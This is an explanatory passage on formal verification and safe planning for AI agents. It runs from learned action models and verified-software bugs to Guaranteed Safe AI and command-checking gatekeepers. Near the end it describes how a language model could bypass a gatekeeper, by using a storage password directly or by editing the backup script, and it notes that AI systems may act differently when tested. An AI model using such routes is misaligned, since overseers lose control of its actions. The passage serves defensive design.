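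Their method assumes that an action's effects on different variables are independent, which is wrong for the backup tool. If the tool makes a copy in 90% of runs and reports a failure in the other 10%, a model that assumes independence predicts both results in 9% of runs and neither in another 9%. *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning* (Deng and Juba, 2026) removes this assumption for actions with a small number of possible outcomes, each of which can change any number of variables. Its algorithm permits an action only in states where the learned model is accurate. Juba and Stern left open whether a program can also learn exogenous events, such as the cleanup job, with similar guarantees.

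A program can learn a model by choosing its own experiments instead of relying on existing records. Verma, Karia and Srivastava (2023), in *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings*, argue that learning from passively collected records can produce incorrect models because the program can't test alternatives. Their program compares candidate models that differ in one precondition or effect. It uses a FOND planner to find a policy for which two candidates predict different results, has the agent run the policy in a simulator, and discards the candidate whose prediction was wrong.

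In five simulated settings, including a café robot and a group of elevators, the learned models almost exactly matched the true ones. Verma and colleagues prove that the learned outcome lists are complete if the program uses the same variables as the true model. But each query in the experiments used only five runs, and five runs have about a 0.5% chance of including an outcome that occurs once in 1,000 runs. The program collects more runs as it makes more queries, but it can still miss rare outcomes. The simulator may also lack some outcomes, as the Remote Agent's could. Testing on a real disk avoids this problem, but the program may have to destroy a file to learn that an interrupted backup can destroy one.

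### Models written by language models

A language model can write a domain model from a text description, without any records. *LLMs as Planning Modelers* (Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise, 2025) surveys nearly 80 papers on using language models to write, repair or evaluate planning models. About 30 of the methods produce only the initial state and the goal, about 15 only the domain model, and about 15 both.

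High scores on the first task are weak evidence of ability on the others. One method translated task descriptions with nearly 100% accuracy using GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early model, but it did not have to work out what any action does. Tantakoun and colleagues consider writing the domain model harder. They describe a study of repairs in which language models were good at correcting syntax but less reliable at correcting meaning. A missing outcome is an error of meaning, because the file is still syntactically valid without it.

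The survey describes several ways to evaluate generated models:

| Measure | What it tests | Would it reveal that a backup can destroy the file? |
|---|---|---|
| executability | whether planning software can process the model | no |
| solvability | whether a planner finds a plan | no |
| component F1 | whether preconditions and effects match a reference model | only if the reference includes this outcome |
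| operational equivalence | whether the model and a reference accept the same plans | only if the reference includes this outcome |

Text2World, a benchmark for generated domain models, measures executability, component F1, and the similarity of the generated text to a reference. None of these measures compares the outcome lists with a real system. F1 combines the share of generated components that are correct with the share of reference components that the generated model includes. If a reference has 100 effects and the generated model has 99 of them and nothing else, its F1 score is 0.995, even if the missing effect is the destruction of the original.

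A less complete domain model can even score higher. If the reference omits power cuts, as the hand-written backup model does, a language model that includes an interrupted backup as a possible outcome scores lower than one that leaves it out.

A language model may also score highly because it has memorised the test domains. The Text2World study found that many test domains from an earlier study had probably appeared in the language models' training data. Some researchers replace the names in a domain with nonsense words, but a language model may still recognise the domain's structure.

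Much of the work in the survey dates from 2023 and 2024, so its error rates may not apply to current language models. But a more capable language model does not fix the problem with the reference models. The survey also mostly concerns deterministic planning, the only kind that Tantakoun and colleagues' software library supports. A deterministic model leaves out even the reported failure that the backup model includes.

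### Different sources of omissions

A learned model can include outcomes that no designer would have thought of. In the earlier example of 300 backups, a learning program that allows several outcomes would pick up the false alarm. But it would miss anything too rare to appear in the records, and someone still has to choose the variables.

Language models have different gaps because they were trained on many descriptions of how software and machines fail, so they may suggest a power cut that appears in no record. Tantakoun and colleagues list a lower risk of overlooking constraints as one reason to use them. They also describe methods that prompt a language model for additional preconditions or effects after a plan has failed. Another method lets the language model add variables as it writes each action. It could in principle introduce *complete*, which a program that learns only from the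 recorded variables cannot do.

A designer could therefore ask a language model for possible outcomes and variables, then test them on the real system. The designer can keep outcomes that the tests can't confirm, since extra outcomes don't invalidate a strong plan.

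## From a proved plan to the claim that an agent avoids harm

A designer who has proved a backup plan safe in a model may want to tell users that the agent won't lose their files. That claim is the conclusion of an argument with four premises:

- Proof: no execution of the plan in the domain model enters a state that satisfies the harm condition.
- Coverage: the model allows every change that the real system can make while the plan runs.
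- Meaning: the harm condition is true whenever the harm that people want to avoid occurs.
- Execution: the software carries out the plan as the planner produced it, and the sensors report the state correctly.

If all four premises are true, the agent avoids the harm. The planner establishes only the proof premise, even if it has built-in harm constraints, as Weld and Etzioni's does.

Let p₁, …, p₄ be the probabilities that each of the four premises is false. The probability that all four are true is at least 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄), even if the errors are related. If the proof is certain and each of the other premises has a 5% chance of being false, this lower bound is 85%. If the proof has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the bound is 84.9%. Checking an existing proof more thoroughly therefore adds little, and working on the other premises is more useful to the designer.

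### Coverage and the moonrise of 1960

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar had picked up reflections from the moon, which the designers had not anticipated. The people assessing the threat judged it a false alarm, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York that day. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) concludes that a proof that the system was correct probably would not have prevented the error.

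Smith's reason is that engineers write both a program and its specification in terms of some model of the world. A proof of correctness shows that the two agree, so he proposes calling the result "relative consistency". Logicians have a detailed theory of how descriptions relate to a model, but Smith writes that nobody has a theory of how the model relates to the world. If the model has no moon, neither the program nor the specification mentions it, and the proof still succeeds.

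The transfer result for plans partly fills this gap, but it takes the real system's behavior as given, so it doesn't help check whether the model covers that behavior.

Smith also argues that every model leaves things out, because a model that included everything would be unusable, whereas actions take place in the whole world. He mentions traffic lights that detect cars by their metal and therefore miss bicycles, and a tractor that was only halfway across a junction when the other road got a green light. His argument shows that the designer needs evidence from outside the model, but it does not show that coverage always fails. Coverage allows a model to ignore any detail that doesn't lead to an unlisted change in its variables, and Smith notes that traffic models can safely ignore the temperaments of taxi drivers.

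Tests of the plan's actions provide some of this evidence. Smith puts most weight on a long record of reliable use in the intended setting, and calls a proof "at best added insurance". He points out that the missile defense system the United States was then planning could never have such a record, because nobody could test it in a real nuclear war.

### Whether the harm condition means what people intend

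Smith uses a program that factors numbers to show how a specification can miss its purpose. Given a number C, the program must produce A and B such that A × B = C. The program satisfies this specification by always returning 1 and C. For the input 14, it returns 1 and 14, but the user expects 2 and 7. If the designer adds that neither A nor B may equal 1, a program can still return −1 and −14.

He makes the same point about a contract for a refrigerator. The buyer might specify the temperature, power use, cost and volume, but forget to say that the door must not fling out projectiles when it opens. People fill such gaps with common sense, but a planner applies a harm condition exactly as written, so the backup planner accepts a partial copy.

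In a 2020 column that egdaylight quotes, the software safety specialist Nancy Leveson writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements", which are errors of this kind. If she is right, the meaning premise needs at least as much scrutiny as the proof.

A designer can test a harm condition by collecting descriptions of runs that users consider harmful and checking that the condition is true in each. The test can't reveal harms that nobody thought to describe, so the designer should ask people who use the system in different ways.

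### Software, hardware and sensors

Other false alarms in the American warning system came from wrong input. In one that Smith describes, an operator loaded a computer with a training tape that simulated a Soviet attack, and that computer then took over from the main machine. In another, a faulty chip put random digits into the number of missiles sighted. A program can process such input exactly as specified and still raise a false alarm.

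For a plan, the execution premise includes two conditions from the transfer result, correct reading and executability. It also requires that the program running the plan have no relevant bugs, such as the Remote Agent's deadlock. The designer can support this premise by testing the complete system on the hardware it will use and by comparing readings from independent sensors.

The designer can also prove that the executing program meets its specification. That proof depends on assumptions about the compiler, the operating system and the processor, but it is still useful if many other people have tested those components.

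### The dispute over program verification

Researchers had been proving small programs correct for decades by the time Smith wrote. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, credits early examples to Alan Turing and John von Neumann. C. A. R. Hoare, a founder of the field, held that people can in principle use a program's text to deduce every consequence of running it.

James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification* (1988, reprinted in 2001) that no deduction from a program's text can guarantee what a physical machine will do. Mathematicians can prove theorems about an algorithm, which is an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process. Applied to planning, his argument is an objection to treating the execution premise as part of the proof.

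In *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven other verification researchers (1989) replied that Fetzer misunderstood the field and wrongly assumed that its purpose was to give an absolute guarantee. They did not dispute that machines can fail, but they denied that verification researchers had promised otherwise, although Hoare's statement, taken literally, amounts to such a promise.

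The mailing-list post *Fetzer* (Ladkin, 2019) summarizes Fetzer's position as the claim that program verification is impossible, and offers a short refutation. Verification compares a program with a specification. If the specification is always true, any program satisfies it, and the proof takes one step. This refutes the claim that no real program can be verified, but only by using a specification that places no constraint on the program. In the same way, a planner can easily prove that the backup agent never meets a harm condition that is always false.

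The two sides agreed more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Fetzer later wrote that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. Leveson, who signed the letter against him, wrote in her 2020 column that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", which is almost exactly Smith's view. They disagreed mainly about how much a proof is worth when the other premises rest on weaker evidence. Tests of verified software give some information about this.

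### Where the bugs in a verified compiler lay

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor. If the compiler has a bug, a proof about the original program may not apply to the instructions that run, and the execution premise may be false. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested 11 C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random programs that each have only one correct result. If a program gives different results when compiled with two different compilers, at least one of the compilers is wrong.

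Over three years, they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. This included CompCert, much of which its developers had proved correct. Its first silent error involved a function that tests whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1. The function should always return true, but the version CompCert compiled returned false.

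This bug and five similar ones were in the part of CompCert that reads the source program, which the developers had not verified. Two more came from an incomplete model of the PowerPC processor. The model omitted a limit on the size of a number in one type of instruction, so CompCert produced instructions with numbers that were too large. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected them, as CompCert's developers had relied on it to do.

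Yang and colleagues found no errors in CompCert's middle stages, which improve the code. Most of the bugs they found in GCC, a widely used compiler, were in the corresponding stages. By early 2011, a development version of CompCert was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could find no mistranslations, after about six years of processor time. Csmith did not generate programs with features such as floating-point numbers or recursion, so the tests provide no evidence about how CompCert handles them.

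### Where the bugs in verified distributed systems lay

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, studied three systems that keep data consistent across several servers: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. The three have between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code, whereas Smith had put the limit of verification in 1985 at several hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues read the code, disrupted the network and file system on purpose, and found 16 bugs:

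| Location | Bugs | Example | Premise that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shim layer (code that connects the verified part to the operating system) | 11 | the network delivered a message twice, and the server applied an old update again | coverage or execution |
| Specification | 2 | a test of a client program checked a condition that was always true | meaning |
| Verification tools | 3 | a tool reported programs as correct after the prover had crashed | proof |
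| Verified protocols | 0 | | |

The duplicated message in Chapar is an unmodeled outcome. The algorithm assumed a reliable network, but the servers used a connection that can lose or repeat messages. A bug in Verdi resembles a missing variable. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function generated from verified code used up the memory reserved for function calls, and another server crashed. The proof did not account for this memory.

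IronFleet's server carried out each request exactly once, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers agreed that the specification lacked the requirement, but said that the promised property, as they understood it, did not include it either. The developers and Fonseca's team could both accept the proof and still disagree about whether users had the guarantee they expected.

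The failure in IronFleet's verification tools shows that even the premise that a plan has been proved depends on software working correctly. The prover shipped with incompatible libraries and crashed on startup. A second tool read the first line of the resulting report, which listed no errors, and ignored a later line about the crash. As a result, it accepted any program, even one that asserted a falsehood. The bugs that caused false approvals were in the software around the provers, not in the parts that reason about proofs.

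Fonseca and colleagues searched for bugs in the verified protocols for more than eight months and found none, whereas mature systems without proofs have many such bugs. This is good evidence that verification removes the errors it targets, but it comes from only three research prototypes, and the study cannot show how many bugs the researchers missed. The proportions may also be different for robots, whose surroundings are harder to describe than a computer network.

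Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests the specification, the verification tools and the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. The designer of the backup agent could similarly cut the power during a backup or fill the disk, and check whether the result is on the outcome list. The designer could also break the plan on purpose, for example by making it delete the original after a partial copy. If the plan checker still approves the plan, the harm condition or the model is missing something.

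### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose applying this kind of argument to advanced AI systems. They argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in such systems, because testers may miss serious failures and because an AI system might behave differently when it detects a test. Their proposal has three components:

- The world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
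- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI system meets the specification in the world model.

The world model, specification and verifier correspond to the domain model, the harm condition and the planner's proof. Dalrymple and colleagues state that the guarantee is relative to the world model. Their definition requires the world model to include all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to allow outcomes beyond those that can really happen. This requirement is the coverage premise, which the verifier does not establish.

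They rank possible world models by how much safety each would provide. A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws rank higher still. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic, for example, also depends on facts about human cells that researchers must learn from data.

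The proposal includes two ways to handle uncertainty about the world model. If the designers can justify probabilities, they can use many models and weight each by how likely it is to be correct. If they can't, they can define a set of possibilities and require the verifier to check the specification for every member. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using such sets for human behavior, because an accurate model of a person may be impossible to inspect. As with an outcome list, designers who define a set face a trade-off between including too many possibilities and too few. Both approaches fail if the real system behaves in a way that none of the models allows.

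Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. They reply, in part, that the guarantee can include the chance of error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, and the proof covers n steps, the agent meets the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this bound is 37% for ε = 0.001 and 99.9% for ε = 0.000001. The designer needs evidence for ε. If the only evidence is a series of independent tests without an error, the smaller value requires about three million test steps, under the same conditions as in later use.

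They also reply that the most worrying AI systems are those that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be too. This only partly supports the claim, because an agent can be very good at reaching its own goals with a model that omits the harm it does to others, as with the robot vacuum cleaner that caught a sleeping woman's hair. A safety proof needs a model that includes those harms as well.

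Dalrymple and colleagues' last reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage, but approaches still differ in how much they assume. The claim that an AI system will never harm anyone requires far more assumptions than the claim that a tool with read-only access cannot change a file, which depends on a few facts about one operating system. They themselves recommend starting with narrow guarantees, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

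For broader uses, they add checks during operation. In their example of a self-driving car, monitors test whether the assumptions in the world model still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over and maintains a smaller set of safety requirements under weaker assumptions. They also acknowledge that attackers have compromised formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. In those cases, the execution premise failed.

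### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, launched a programme in 2024 to develop these ideas. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

By May 2026, the programme had changed direction. Its director, Nora Ammann, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA also cancelled the part that would have trained AI systems for this work and moved its £18 million to tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs. The reason given in an interview published by ARIA (2025) was that many of the necessary AI capabilities were likely to arrive soon without the programme's help.

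The first application is cybersecurity. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified software components, including some on a helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. She plans to extend the methods later to areas such as energy grids and medical devices. ARIA's programme ends in late 2027, and its *Safeguarded AI* page lists a funding round that closes on 31 October 2026.

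Ammann expects AI systems to produce proofs much faster than people can, and writes that trust will then depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. Her programme therefore funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and monitors that compare observations with the model during operation. It also addresses how someone who did not produce a proof can know it applies to the system in front of them, which is a question about the execution premise. These are still plans, so they do not show how well people can check assumptions at the speed AI systems produce proofs.

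### Checking a language model's commands

A gatekeeper can check an AI system's outputs without any information about how the system works. Suppose a language model chooses the backup agent's commands, and a small program checks each one against a policy before it runs. The policy allows "delete original" only if the backup folder is locked and a comparison has just shown that the copy matches the original. The designer can prove that the program never passes a deletion that violates this policy, whatever the language model proposes, even if someone has tricked the model into trying to destroy the file.

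This guarantee covers the agent's commands but not what happens to the files. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly write that, without a world model, a verifier can check only a system's outputs, not their effects. To conclude that the file survives, the designer also needs a correct list of outcomes for every command the policy allows.

The designer must also ensure that every command goes through the check. If the language model has a password for the storage service, it may be able to delete the file without using the gatekeeper. A permitted command can also do more than its name suggests. If the language model can edit the script that "backup" runs, it can add a command that deletes the file, and the gatekeeper will receive only a request for a backup.

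### An accurate claim for the backup agent

The claim "The agent provably never loses a file" leaves out the model, the definition of loss and all the assumptions. An accurate claim about the original plan would not be worth much, because an interrupted backup, a partial copy or the cleanup job can make the plan fail. So suppose the designer has improved the plan.

The new model has five variables: *orig*, *copy*, *complete*, *locked* and *fail*. The agent locks the backup folder, runs the backup, and compares the copy with the original. If they match, it deletes the original. Otherwise, it stops. In the model, "backup" may leave a complete copy, a partial copy or none, with or without reporting a failure, but it never changes *orig*. "Delete original" requires *complete*. The cleanup job can remove a copy only if the folder is unlocked, and the agent never unlocks it.

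The harm condition is "not *orig* and not *complete*". Only "delete original" can make *orig* false, and it requires a complete copy. After the deletion, nothing in the model can remove or damage the copy, so the harm condition never becomes true.

If the designer has also tested the agent on 300 disks, an accurate claim could read as follows:

| Part of the claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| Model and result | In version 2 of the backup model, no execution of the plan reaches the harm condition. A separate program has checked the proof. |
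| Harm condition | The original is gone and no complete copy exists. A copy is complete if it has the same contents as the original, byte for byte. |
| Environment assumptions | The backup tool cannot change the original. The cleanup job skips locked folders. No other program, user or hardware fault changes or removes either file between the comparison and the end of the plan. |
| Execution assumptions | The comparison reads both files correctly. The agent follows the plan, and "delete original" removes only the original. |
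| Test evidence | We ran the plan once on each of 300 disks, chosen at random from those our customers use, and saw no unlisted outcome. For similar disks and conditions, the 95% upper bound on the rate of outcomes that our tests can detect is 1% per run. |
| Monitors | Just before the deletion, a monitor checks the lock and compares the files again. It blocks the deletion if either check fails. After each action, it stops the agent if the observed state is not on the outcome list. It cannot restore a lost file. |
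| Exclusions | The claim does not cover disk failures after the plan ends, the file's permissions and dates, or effects on other files. |

Most users will not read a table like this, but a short version can still be accurate: "The agent deletes your original only after checking that the copy is identical. You could still lose the file if the disk fails or another program changes the copy."
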